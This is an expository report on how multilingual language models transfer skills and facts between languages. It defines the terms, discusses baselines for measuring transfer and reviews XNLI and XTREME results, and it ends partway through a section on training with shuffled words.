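# Cross-lingual skill transfer and cross-lingual knowledge transfer in multilingual language models: definitions and evaluation

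## Background: multilingual models, training stages and ways of testing

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. Developers rarely have the same material in every language, so much of what the model learns comes from text in one or a few languages, most often English. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when an ability or a fact learned in one language carries over to the model's performance in another.

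Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of English news articles paired with short summaries, but no Swahili summaries, then asks it to summarize a Swahili news article in Swahili. The article contains all the information needed for the summary. The model lacks only practice at summarizing in Swahili.

Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German. German web pages mention this often, but pages in other languages hardly ever do, so a model's training data probably contains the fact only in German. If a user asks in Korean who dubs Brad Pitt in Germany, the model must produce a name it learned from German text, although it can already answer short questions in Korean. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to introduce its benchmark of facts recorded in only one language.

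The source language is the language in which the model learned the skill or was trained on the fact, and the target language is the language of the test. In the summarising case, the source language is English and the target language is Swahili; in the dubbing case, they are German and Korean.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and instruction tuning

Developers train these models in stages, and the models tend to acquire skills and facts at different stages. Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives raw text with pieces missing, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the missing pieces well. Some models fill gaps in the middle of a passage and others predict the next word. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates how a model can retain facts from pre-training.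 In its example, the model fills gaps in a sentence that gives Franklin Roosevelt's date of birth as January 1882. After some later training in answering questions, the model produces the date when asked, without any text to consult.

Multilingual pre-training does the same with several languages at once. For a model of two languages with text collections $C_1$ and $C_2$, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, write the quantity that training minimises as

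$$L(C_1 + C_2) = L(C_1) + L(C_2),$$

where $L$ is the error in predicting hidden words. Nothing in this sum rewards the model for treating a German sentence and its Korean translation alike. The languages share only the weights and a common vocabulary of word pieces, and whatever transfer occurs is a by-product.

Languages have very unequal shares of the training data. The pre-training corpus listed in *MrBERT* (2026) contains 6.11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 4.12 trillion, about two thirds, are English. German has 174 billion, just under 3%, and Welsh has less than one billion. Larger models can be trained on an even higher proportion of data in their main languages. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a model scaled to a trillion parameters, with multilingual data covering about 30 languages making up 4% of the corpus. *UberWeb* (2026) puts the multilingual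 share at 8% for Llama 3.2 and 12% for SmolLM3.

Swahili has less text than German in absolute terms too. For the experiments in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the researchers could draw roughly as much web text in French or Japanese as they had in English, about 100 billion tokens. For Swahili, Hindi and Bengali, they used everything in the same web collection and still had much less. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) explains that when target-language text is this scarce, a model lacks most world knowledge unless it can get it from the language with more text.

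Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. It typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The paper names the need for a new dataset for every task as the method's main drawback. Working in many languages makes this worse, because each task then needs a dataset in each language. This is the practical reason for wanting a summariser trained in English to work in Swahili.

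Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each phrased as a request. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) trained a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets reworded as instructions, such as asking whether a film review is positive or negative. The tuned model was then tested on kinds of task left out of the tuning, and it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. It had learned to follow requests in general, a skill that could also carry over to requests in another language.

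In the two opening cases, facts come mostly from pre-training and skills from fine-tuning. But models can also learn skills in pre-training, because web text contains summaries, questions with answers, and translations. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) attributes the translation ability of large language models to multilingual and parallel text that happened to be in their pre-training data, with no explicit training for the task. A model can therefore have a skill in a target language before any fine-tuning.

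### Closed-book and open-book questions

Roberts and colleagues introduced the term "closed-book question answering" for a test in which the model gets only a question. They compare it to an exam for which students must memorise the material. In an open-book exam, students may look things up; similarly, open-book systems search a collection of documents before answering. In reading comprehension, an easier variant, the model is given the right passage and doesn't have to search. Later work often calls this variant "open-book" too. In both variants the model can read the answer in a text, which is the property that matters for transfer.

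Closed-book scores depend heavily on model size. Roberts and colleagues found that accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, rose from 29.1% for a model with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for one with 11 billion. The scores were probably too low. The researchers read 150 answers to another question set that the automatic check had marked wrong, and judged only 62% to be real errors. One rejected answer gave an actress's full name where the answer key had "kate mulgrew". Others were correct answers missing from the key, or replies to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date. Such literal marking would reject more correct answers across languages, where the same name can have several spellings.

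*NanoKnow* (2026) reports that every version of a small language model became much more accurate when the prompt included a passage from its own pre-training data that contained the answer, although the relative gain shrank as the models grew. Goldman and colleagues found a large gain across languages when they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, questions like the one about Tobias Meister. It answered 34.5% of the items correctly in both the source and the target language from memory, and 94.3% when the prompt included the relevant passage in the source language. The model could read German and answer in Korean, but it often failed to recall the German fact without the passage. The Swahili summariser doesn't need to recall the facts because its article is always in the prompt.

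### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

"Zero-shot" has two common meanings in this literature. In work on cross-lingual transfer, it means that the model has had no training for the task in the target language. Deshpande and colleagues call their set-up zero-shot because they fine-tune on no target-language data, however much source-language data they use. *Recipe for Zero-shot POS Tagging* (2024) compares this to a student taking an Afrikaans exam after studying only Dutch and German.

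In work on prompting, the number in terms like "zero-shot" is the number of worked examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues call a test few-shot when the prompt contains a handful of solved examples (typically 10 to 100 in their case), one-shot when it contains one, and zero-shot when it contains only an instruction. The weights stay fixed in all three. Goldman and Shaham (2025) use "zero-shot" this way in *ECLeKTic* to describe giving a model just the question, without examples or surrounding text. A summariser fine-tuned on English articles is zero-shot in Swahili in the cross-lingual sense, but not in the prompting sense, because it has had thousands of examples of the task. Brown and colleagues note in a footnote that the term "zero-shot transfer" is potentially ambiguous.

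Papers still use "zero-shot" in different senses. *Few-Shot Multilingual Open-Domain QA from 5 Examples* (2025) applies the term to prompts that contain solved examples, because none of the examples is in the target language. *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer* (2023) allows no target-language data at any stage, including pre-training. This stricter definition excludes most experiments described as zero-shot, such as transfer from Italian to Spanish with a multilingual model whose developers deliberately included Spanish in pre-training.

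To avoid confusion over terms, this report uses two plain names for the ways of testing. In *fine-tune-then-test*, the experimenter trains a model on source-language data they choose, then tests it in target languages. In *direct testing*, the experimenter queries a finished model in target languages with no further training. Goldman and colleagues make the same distinction, but call direct testing "zero-shot evaluation". They note that fine-tuning gives more control over the data, while direct testing takes fewer resources and is closer to how models behave in ordinary use.

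This loss of control is serious because, in direct testing, even the source language is partly a guess. An experimenter who fine-tunes a model on English summaries knows where the summarising examples in that stage came from, but one who queries a commercial chatbot does not know what it was trained on, which may have included Swahili summaries. Goldman and colleagues infer a fact's source language by checking 12 Wikipedia editions and finding the only one with an article on the topic. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) treat English as the source for mathematics and exam questions, but acknowledge that training and test data cannot be cleanly separated for large models.

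### From parsers to large language models

Goldman and colleagues trace the idea behind "cross-lingual transfer" back at least to McDonald, Petrov and Hall (2011), in *Multi-Source Transfer of Delexicalized Dependency Parsers*. A dependency parser identifies, for each word in a sentence, which other word it depends on. Training one required sentences with hand-made grammatical analyses, which many languages lacked. McDonald and colleagues trained a parser on English but hid the words from it, leaving only their part-of-speech labels. There were twelve of these, including noun, verb and adjective. Hiding the words lowered accuracy on English from 89.3% to 82.5%, but it meant the parser could run on any language whose words had the same twelve labels.

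They tested it on eight European languages. Given correct part-of-speech labels, the English parser attached 57.0% of words to the right head on average, compared with 33.2% for a parser trained without any analysed sentences. Its accuracy ranged from 45.9% for Danish to 69.2% for Portuguese. The paper credits Zeman and Resnik, who had moved parsers between languages in this way in 2008. It already uses "source" and "target" for the languages. Only a skill moved between them, because a parser that gets no words as input cannot store facts about the people or things they name.

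Part-of-speech labels carry little information, so researchers next looked for a shared representation across languages that kept the words. *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning* (Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) reviews the method that became common. A program learns a list of numbers for every word, separately for each language, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. A linear transformation then maps the languages into one space. Early versions needed a bilingual dictionary to find the transformation. By 2017 as few as 25 word pairs were enough, and soon afterwards researchers needed none.

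Multilingual BERT removed the need for the separate mapping step. Google pre-trained it on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, found that it transferred skills surprisingly well. They fine-tuned it to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, and tested it on Hindi, which uses Devanagari. It labelled 91% of the Hindi words correctly, although none of its labelled training data was in Devanagari. When they fine-tuned it on English and tested it on Japanese, it labelled only 49% of the words correctly, which they thought might be due to the difference in word order.

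Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, extended the test to five tasks and 39 languages. They chose their training settings by performance on English alone, so this choice used no labelled target-language data. The model was still competitive with the best published transfer methods on each task. Fine-tuning in one language and testing in others became the standard experiment. By 2021, when *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* appeared, the models usually tested were multilingual BERT and mT5, which was pre-trained on web text in 101 languages.

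Labelling words and parsing sentences require little knowledge of the world, so these experiments revealed little about factual knowledge. Testing that knowledge became more important with large language models, because people ask them about all kinds of subjects. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tuned a model on English instructions only and gave it requests in French, Portuguese and Russian. The replies were mostly fluent and in the right language, but they were less factually accurate than the English replies. On a scale from 0 to 2, human judges rated factual accuracy at 1.80 in English and 1.46 on average in the other three languages. Neither using a base model with more multilingual pre-training nor adding translated instructions closed this gap.

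Since then, the gap between the two kinds of transfer has widened. Bajpai and colleagues compared 20 models using a score on which 1 means equal performance in the source and target languages. The median rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on multiple-choice exam questions. They found no such improvement on Goldman and colleagues' fact-recall questions. They acknowledge that contamination may explain part of the progress on the other two benchmarks, since the test questions could have been in the newer models' training data.

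Papers use the term "cross-lingual knowledge transfer" in different ways. Chirkova and Nikoulina used it in work that was mainly about the ability to follow instructions, and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* uses it for anything a model learns in one language and applies in another. By contrast, *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (2026) treats knowledge transfer as a property to measure in its own right, and notes that how it is affected by methods that improve fluency and translation is poorly understood.

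## What counts as a skill, what counts as knowledge, and what counts as transfer

Goldman and colleagues define cross-lingual skill transfer as the ability to use a skill in languages other than the one in which the model learned it. Their examples are summarising in many languages after learning from English data, and following instructions in many languages after exposure to only a few. They define cross-lingual knowledge transfer as the ability to retrieve a fact from one language's data when the question comes in any language. *LiveCLKTBench* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) restates both definitions almost unchanged, describing skill transfer as "the generalization of abilities" to unseen languages and knowledge transfer as reproducing in one language a fact that the model acquired in another.

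An "unseen" language here is one in which the model has had no training for the task, even if it was trained on plenty of ordinary text in that language. The definitions don't specify how transfer happens inside the model. Goldman and colleagues suggest two ways a model might answer a Korean question with a fact from German pages, both of which would count as transfer. It could store the fact in a language-independent form, or it could translate the fact internally when asked the question.

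Facts are treated separately because a model cannot work them out. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) contrasts reasoning and command of a language, which build on generalisation, with factual knowledge, which depends on specific facts in the training data. A model that has summarised thousands of English articles has learned something it can apply to a Swahili one, but it cannot infer who dubs Brad Pitt from facts about other actors.

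### Six kinds of test

Goldman and colleagues also sort studies by how they test the model (fine-tune-then-test or direct testing) and by where the facts are. Parametric knowledge is stored in the model's weights during training, while contextual knowledge is given in the prompt with the question. These distinctions are independent, except that they apply the parametric/contextual one only to knowledge, so there are six kinds of test.

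To study skills, *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (Shaham, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 4,640 requests and responses in one language, then tested it on requests in eleven others. It repeated this for each of the twelve languages. *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) did no training. It had two copies of the same model play each other at games such as noughts and crosses, with one copy instructed in German, for example, and the other in English.

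To test parametric knowledge, Guo and colleagues trained models on source-language documents about recent films, music and sports, then asked questions about the documents in other languages. Goldman and colleagues instead questioned models that were already trained. In *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, Rajaee and Monz (2024) tested contextual knowledge. They fine-tuned three models to find answers in English passages, then gave them a passage in one language and a question in another.

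| What may transfer | Way of testing | Study | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Fine-tune-then-test | Shaham and colleagues | Follow requests in languages absent from its tuning data |
| Skill | Direct testing | Cheng and colleagues | Play equally well whatever the language of the game |
| Parametric knowledge | Fine-tune-then-test | Guo and colleagues | Recall newly learned facts in another language |
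| Parametric knowledge | Direct testing | Goldman and colleagues, closed-book test | Recall facts that only one language's Wikipedia covers |
| Contextual knowledge | Fine-tune-then-test | Rajaee and Monz, question answering | Find the answer in a passage in another language |
| Contextual knowledge | Direct testing | Goldman and colleagues, open-book test | Answer from a source-language passage in the prompt |

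The two contextual rows are close to skill transfer because the model doesn't have to recall anything. They are still called knowledge transfer because a fact moves from the language of the passage to the language of the answer. Rajaee and Monz also ran their test with the passage and question in the same language. That version tests only a skill, since no fact moves between languages.

### Comparing performance with and without the source language

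Both definitions credit a result in the target language to something the model learned in the source language. A high score in the target language doesn't establish this, because the model might have scored just as well without the source-language training. Goldman and colleagues and Guo and colleagues don't write out the comparison that would settle it, but their definitions imply one:

$$T = S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}$$

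$S_{\text{with}}$ is the model's score in the target language after exposure to the skill or fact in the source language. $S_{\text{without}}$ is the score on the same test of an otherwise identical model without that exposure. Suppose a model scores 25 on Swahili summaries before training on English ones and 30 afterward. The English training accounts for only 5 of the 30 points.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, define a similar difference for facts. They took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian. Their measure of transfer is

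$$E[Y \mid do(X_e{=}1, X_p{=}0, M{=}0)] - E[Y \mid do(X_e{=}0, X_p{=}0, M{=}0)],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly in Persian and 0 if not, and $E$ is the average. $X_e$ records whether the fact was available in the English data and $X_p$ whether it was available in the Persian data. $M$ stands for cues that allow a good guess, such as an Iranian name pointing to an Iranian city. The operator $do$ means that the experimenter sets these values instead of just observing them. $X_p$ is zero in both terms because a model that has read the fact in Persian may gain nothing from English, however good it is at transfer.

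In practice, Oji and colleagues could only approximate this. They deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of a test fact, and they offered wrong answers that closely resembled the right one. But their English model already existed, and they had no copy of it that lacked the English facts. They assumed in their derivation that such a copy would score 20%, since each question had five possible answers. The model trained on the reduced Persian data scored 32.4%, which is 12.4 points above chance. The English model had scored 26.0% on the same Persian questions before any Persian training, and they treat that score as their practical floor. Measured from that floor, the gain is 6.4 points, about half as large.

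The difference can also be negative. *ATLAS* (2025) compares a model trained half on a source language and half on a target language with a model trained on the target language alone. Its score reflects how much training text the two models need to predict target-language text equally well, and is negative when the source language slows learning. Predicting text draws on grammar, skills and facts, so the score measures the source language's overall effect and doesn't show which of them transferred.

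Shaham and colleagues use two baselines. Their main score compares each model with one tuned in the target language, and 50% means the two are equally good. This score shows how close transfer comes to training in the target language, but a model could do well on it without gaining anything from the source language. They therefore also compare the tuned models with PaLM 2 before instruction tuning, and find large improvements across languages. Only this second comparison corresponds to $T$.

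### What a test has to hold fixed

A skill test should supply all the facts the task requires, as a news article does when the task is to summarize it. Otherwise a model that lacks a fact can appear to lack the skill. The tasks should also be equally hard in every language. In their game-based test, Cheng and colleagues kept the boards, cards, rules and legal moves identical and changed only the language of the instructions and observations. They also tested each language on both sides in every pairing, because moving first is an advantage in some games.

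Earlier exposure to the skill is harder to control, because no one can find and remove every pre-training text that might have taught it. In fine-tune-then-test, the experimenter can account for this by testing the model before fine-tuning and subtracting that score from the later one. Direct testing has no such baseline. Cheng and colleagues didn't know what their three models had been trained on, and they say that they study whether a model can use a skill in each language, not whether it acquired the skill through one of them. A model that plays equally well in German and English may have learned the skill from both. Successful transfer would also produce equal play, so the games strictly measure cross-lingual consistency of a skill.

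When testing whether facts transfer, the main thing to control is the model's exposure to them in the target language. Guo and colleagues chose films, songs and matches from at least six months after the end of a model's training data. They asked the model for a short summary of each, discarded any it described correctly, and then trained it on source-language documents about the rest. The model must be able to understand the question and write the answer in the target language, or it may fail for reasons unrelated to the fact. It must also have learned the fact in the source language, so the transfer score counts only items that it answers correctly in that language.

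A correct answer in a target language after this procedure can come from guessing as well as transfer, so Guo and colleagues go too far in concluding that any such answer must come from transfer. Their questions have four options, so random guessing would get about a quarter right, and neither of the two scores they use corrects for this. Testing the model on the same questions before giving it the documents would provide the missing $S_{\text{without}}$.

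Deleting or adding training data also changes how much text the model is trained on, which could itself affect scores. Oji and colleagues deleted 8.5% of the Persian tokens. As a control, they trained another model after removing a similar amount of text that mentioned none of the test facts' subjects or answers. This model scored as well in Persian as one trained on all the data, so losing text had not in itself lowered the scores.

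### Conflicting uses of "knowledge transfer"

Goldman and colleagues credit the distinction between skill and knowledge to Rajaee and Monz, but Rajaee and Monz make a different distinction. By "knowledge" they mean linguistic knowledge, an understanding of what sentences mean in each language. They contrast it with surface patterns, such as high word overlap between two sentences, which makes it likely that one follows from the other. They asked which of the two explains good scores in new languages on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and finding an answer in a passage. They warn that fully separating the two is "almost impossible" for most language tasks.

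None of these tasks requires a fact about the world that the model learned in another language. The tasks test skills under Goldman and colleagues' definitions, or contextual knowledge when the passage and the question are in different languages. Yet Goldman and colleagues list the paper as an example of work on parametric knowledge, and Guo and colleagues repeat this classification.

Other researchers say "knowledge transfer" when they are studying skills. In *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) fine-tuned models in English to summarise news and answer questions about a supplied paragraph, then tested them in other languages. *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023) defines cross-lingual transfer as moving "certain knowledge" between languages, then describes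 fine-tuning on labelled examples of a task. *Self-Translate-Train* (2024) uses the more exact term "task knowledge" for what such training provides.

Broad definitions are also common. *Merging Language and Domain Specific Models* (2025) defines cross-lingual knowledge transfer as any use of what a model learned in one language to improve its performance in another, which covers both skills and facts. The missing baseline is also a problem for work that uses such broad definitions. One research question in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* is whether multilingual training improves translation through transfer, or only because the model sees more text in the target language.

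"Knowledge" can reasonably refer to everything a model has learned, but this broad use makes it easy to miss that skills and facts can behave quite differently. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, has a section headed "Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer" that is mostly about reasoning. The section opens with the finding that reasoning abilities can transfer without much multilingual training. A few sentences later, it describes work in which reasoning transferred almost perfectly between languages while recall of facts faltered. Someone who read only the heading and the opening could easily conclude that facts transfer well.

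### Hard cases

Franklin Roosevelt's date of birth is a fact, because a model can't learn it by practising on other people's dates of birth. Summarising is a skill, because each article supplies its own content and the model has to do the same kind of work on all of them. In less obvious cases, one check is to add the missing information to the prompt. If a single sentence of information corrects the answer, the model probably lacked a fact. The check isn't decisive, since worked examples in a prompt can also bring out a skill.

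A mathematical procedure is harder to classify as skill or knowledge, because people can both state it as a fact and carry it out. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pre-training documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. When the questions asked for the slope of a line, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence the others similarly, even though the numbers were different. Many of the most influential documents demonstrated a method in formulas or code. Answers to different factual questions depended on mostly separate documents. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions, but almost never for the mathematical ones. So the models seem to learn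 procedures as one would expect them to learn a skill, at least for simple mathematics. The study didn't compare languages.

The game of Nim shows how a procedure can still depend on recall. Players take turns removing objects from piles, and the complete winning method is to write the pile sizes in binary, add them without carrying, and make a move that leaves a total of zero. From piles of 3, 4 and 5, for example, a player should take two objects from the pile of 3. Cheng and colleagues found that in Arabic and Hebrew, two of their three models much less often mentioned this method, opened with the best move, or won. Most of the mentions in those languages came from games in which the model had switched to the Latin alphabet while reasoning. Although their paper is about skills, Cheng and colleagues interpret this result as a failure to reach existing knowledge. Counting mentions measures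 something like recall of a fact, but the win rate depends on both recalling the method and applying it. To test only the skill, an experimenter could explain the method in the prompt, in the language of the game.

In a German business letter, the first sentence after the salutation and its comma normally begins with a lowercase letter, and no comma follows the closing "Mit freundlichen Grüßen". English letters can't teach a model either rule. If a model fine-tuned on English letters then writes a correct German one, it may have learned from the English examples how to organise a letter and state its purpose, but it must have learned the lowercase convention from German text. A model without the English fine-tuning would know that convention just as well, so the convention adds nothing to $T$. The English examples could even lower $T$ if they led the model to start with a capital.

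If a user asks in Korean how German letters begin, the same convention is a fact the model has to know, and a correct answer may involve knowledge transfer from German to Korean. In a test of letter-writing, a company that wants usable German letters should grade the conventions along with everything else, while a researcher who wants to know what carried over from English should score them separately.

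Writing a name in another script can take both skill and knowledge. To answer the Brad Pitt question in Korean, a model may have to write "Tobias Meister" in the Korean alphabet. It can usually do this by matching sounds, which is a skill, but some names have an established spelling that it has to know. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* criticises an earlier benchmark, CLiKA, for mixing the translation of names with the learning of invented facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model translated 89% of CLiKA's names correctly into French and none into Chinese, so a wrong answer in Chinese might only mean that the model failed to translate the name.

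The replacement benchmark in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* uses invented people with Polish names, because other languages often leave such names unchanged. On facts learned in English, the same Llama model scored 27% in Chinese, compared with 7.5% on CLiKA. But trouble with names can't fully explain CLiKA's low scores, because the model scored only 7% there in French, where it translated the names well. On the new benchmark, it still scored much higher in French (47%) than in Chinese. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) likewise reports 13% lower accuracy when the language of the question and the language of the fact use different scripts. An experimenter testing whether a fact transferred should accept any recognisable spelling of a name, though a misspelling would still count as an error in a Korean encyclopedia.

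Exam questions often require both a fact and an inference. "How old was Franklin Roosevelt when he became president in March 1933?" requires knowing that he was born in January 1882 and subtracting to get 51. If a model answers correctly in English but not in Korean, it may have failed to recall the date or failed to subtract. Giving the date of birth in the question would test the inference, and asking only for the date would test recall. Average exam scores are ambiguous in the same way. They can rise because the model recalls more facts in the target language, because it reasons better in that language, or because the exam has fewer questions that depend on recall. The original question is still the right test for a teacher in Seoul who wants to know whether students can rely on the model's answers.

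## Testing skill transfer on language-understanding tasks

In a language-understanding task, a model reads a short text and labels it or finds a phrase in it. These tasks suit tests of skill transfer because the text supplies most of the information needed to answer, and a program can grade the answers in any language. The most common is probably XNLI, which tests natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave".

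To build the *XNLI* test, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) took 250 sentences from each of ten English sources, including telephone conversations, government documents and a novel. For each sentence, or premise, paid workers wrote three hypotheses, one per label, which made 7,500 pairs. Professional translators put the pairs into 14 other languages, and the researchers copied the labels from the English. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately so that nothing from a premise would be added to its hypothesis.

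Translation can change the relation between two sentences. In one Chinese item, "upright" became "sitting upright", which contradicted a premise about standing. Such errors seem rare, since two bilingual annotators chose the agreed label for 85% of sampled English items and 83% of sampled French ones.

### The standard procedure

Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *XTREME*, combined XNLI with eight other tasks in a benchmark covering 40 languages. Their procedure is fine-tune-then-test with English as the source language. For XNLI it has five steps:

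1. Take a model pre-trained on raw text in many languages.
2. Fine-tune it on 392,702 labelled English pairs.
3. Choose the training settings by its accuracy on separate English pairs.
4. Test it on the same 5,010 pairs in every language, with no further training.
5. Subtract its average score in the other languages from its English score.

The last step gives the cross-lingual transfer gap,

$$G = S_{\text{en}} - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t \in L} S_t,$$

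where $S_{\text{en}}$ is the English score, $L$ is the set of target languages and $S_t$ is the score in target language $t$. Multilingual BERT had a gap of 16.5 points on XNLI. XLM-R, a stronger model pre-trained on far more web text in 100 languages, had a gap of 10.2. The gap varied by task. On XQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, it was 25.0 points for multilingual BERT and 16.3 for XLM-R. On part-of-speech labelling, the better model hardly helped (25.5 and 24.3).

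A small gap can also mean that a model is equally poor in every language, so the gap has to be read alongside the scores. On XNLI, multilingual BERT averaged 65.4% and XLM-R 79.2%, while people score about 92.8% in English. Both models are encoders, which turn text into numbers and need an added classifier to choose a label. Before fine-tuning, that classifier is untrained and can only guess, so the baseline $S_{\text{without}}$ is close to the one third expected from random guessing. The English training therefore clearly improved performance in other languages.

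Multilingual BERT's skill transfer was uneven from item to item. Hu and colleagues found that it correctly answered, on average, only 71.8% of the items in another language that it had answered correctly in English. On items it had got wrong in English, its accuracy in other languages was about chance level.

### English as the source language

Hu and colleagues chose English because many tasks have labelled data in no other language, and they acknowledged that it isn't generally the best source. Turc, Lee and colleagues tested the choice in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*. They fine-tuned the same model separately on each of XNLI's 15 languages and measured

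$$R_{s,t} = \frac{A_{s,t}}{A_{t,t}},$$

where $A_{s,t}$ is the score in target language $t$ of a model fine-tuned in source language $s$. The denominator is the score of a model fine-tuned in the target language itself. Dividing by it allows for some languages being harder than others, which the gap to English does not.

Fine-tuning multilingual BERT on English recovered 91.3% of the target-language score, averaged over all 15 languages. Fine-tuning on German did 2.0 points better than English, and Russian did 1.6 points better. With mT5, the advantages were 2.2 and 2.5 points. Urdu did 11.4 points worse than English with multilingual BERT, but only 0.7 points worse with mT5. On XQuAD, however, English was the best of the three sources tried for mT5, beating German by 3.0 points and Russian by 4.2 on the other target languages. That lead disappeared or reversed in a version of mT5 with much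 less pre-training, spread evenly across languages.

All the non-English training sets were machine translations of the English one, so their content was the same. Even so, training on a translation worked better than training on the English original.

### Effects of translation

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) offer an explanation in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*. Translating a premise and a hypothesis separately can turn a word they share in English into two different words. Models trained on English inference data tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, so they miss entailments in translated pairs. XLM-R predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of those in other languages, while the true share is one third in both cases.

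To test the explanation, Artetxe and colleagues translated the English training data into Finnish and back into English, again handling premises and hypotheses separately. Training on the resulting English text raised the model's average accuracy across the XNLI languages from 81.0% to 83.2%. Training on the Finnish translation gave 83.4%.

The advantage that Turc and colleagues found for German and Russian is of similar size, and it may largely be an advantage of translated text over original text. They compared machine translation with human translation, and the same languages beat English either way. But both versions were translations and the English was original, so the comparison can't rule out a general advantage for translated text. Such an advantage wouldn't explain why some translated sets did much better than others, so the choice of source language probably does matter.

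Artetxe and colleagues also wrote a new test of 2,490 pairs in Spanish and had it translated into English. XLM-R, fine-tuned on the original English data, scored 81.0% on the Spanish pairs and 77.5% on their English translations, so the transfer gap, as usually calculated, would be negative. The researchers conclude that XNLI had exaggerated the gap. The problem was milder in XQuAD, whose translators saw each question together with its passage. Artetxe and colleagues advise benchmark makers to write items separately in each language, start from a language other than English, or at least translate whole documents.

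### Inputs in two languages

Relying on shared words can raise scores on translated pairs as well as lower them. If an Urdu premise and hypothesis share many words, a model could apply this cue from English and often pick the right label without having learned to compare meanings. Negative words are another cue. Conneau and colleagues found that a translation of "no", "not" or "never" was one of the two best clues to contradiction in every XNLI language. In the English dataset on which they modelled XNLI, a classifier that saw only one of the two sentences could reach 53%. Multilingual BERT scored slightly lower in Rajaee and Monz's experiments, with 50.3% in Swahili and 52.3% in Thai, so beating random guessing is weak evidence of the full skill.

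Rajaee and Monz tried to remove the shared words by mixing languages. Because every XNLI item exists in all 15 languages, they could pair an Arabic premise with a Spanish hypothesis and keep the label. They fine-tuned three encoder models on ordinary English pairs, then compared their accuracy on same-language and mixed-language pairs. Multilingual BERT's average accuracy fell from 65.7% to 54.5%. On XQuAD, they put the question in one language and the passage in another. XLM-R's F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer match those of the correct one, fell from 72.0 to 36.8.

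The loss on XNLI came entirely from entailment items, where multilingual BERT's accuracy dropped from 61.3% to 22.3%. Its accuracy on the other items rose slightly, from 67.3% to 70.5%. A model that relies on shared words to predict entailment would show this pattern when the two sentences share almost none. Rajaee and Monz conclude that the models had mostly transferred biases in the data. They also mention another possible explanation, that the models treat a difference in language as a difference in meaning.

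A simpler possibility is that the models' training included no mixed pairs. Rajaee and Monz therefore fine-tuned multilingual BERT on mixed pairs. Training on Arabic premises with English hypotheses raised accuracy on that combination from 64.1% to 75.9%. On English premises with Arabic hypotheses, however, accuracy was 39.2%, compared with 56.5% after ordinary English training. Average accuracy over all combinations hardly changed (54.9% and 55.3%). So unfamiliarity explains some of the loss, but training on one combination didn't help the model handle others.

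Mixed inputs are also a harder test than the definition of skill transfer requires. Someone who has a Swahili premise and a Swahili hypothesis doesn't need a model that can compare Swahili with Thai. The third model, InfoXLM, had seen translated sentence pairs in pre-training, and its F1 score on XQuAD fell much less, from 73.8 to 64.5. On same-language inputs it was only slightly better than XLM-R. So relating two languages seems to be partly a separate ability, which a model can lack while still performing the task within each language.

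### Training on shuffled words

In their other experiment, Rajaee and Monz randomly shuffled the words of the English training examples, fine-tuned multilingual BERT on them, and tested it on normal text. They shuffled the words within each sentence for XNLI and PAWS-X (which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases), but only within the questions for XQuAD. If a model does as well after this training as after normal training, its score can't depend on anything it learned from word order during fine-tuning.

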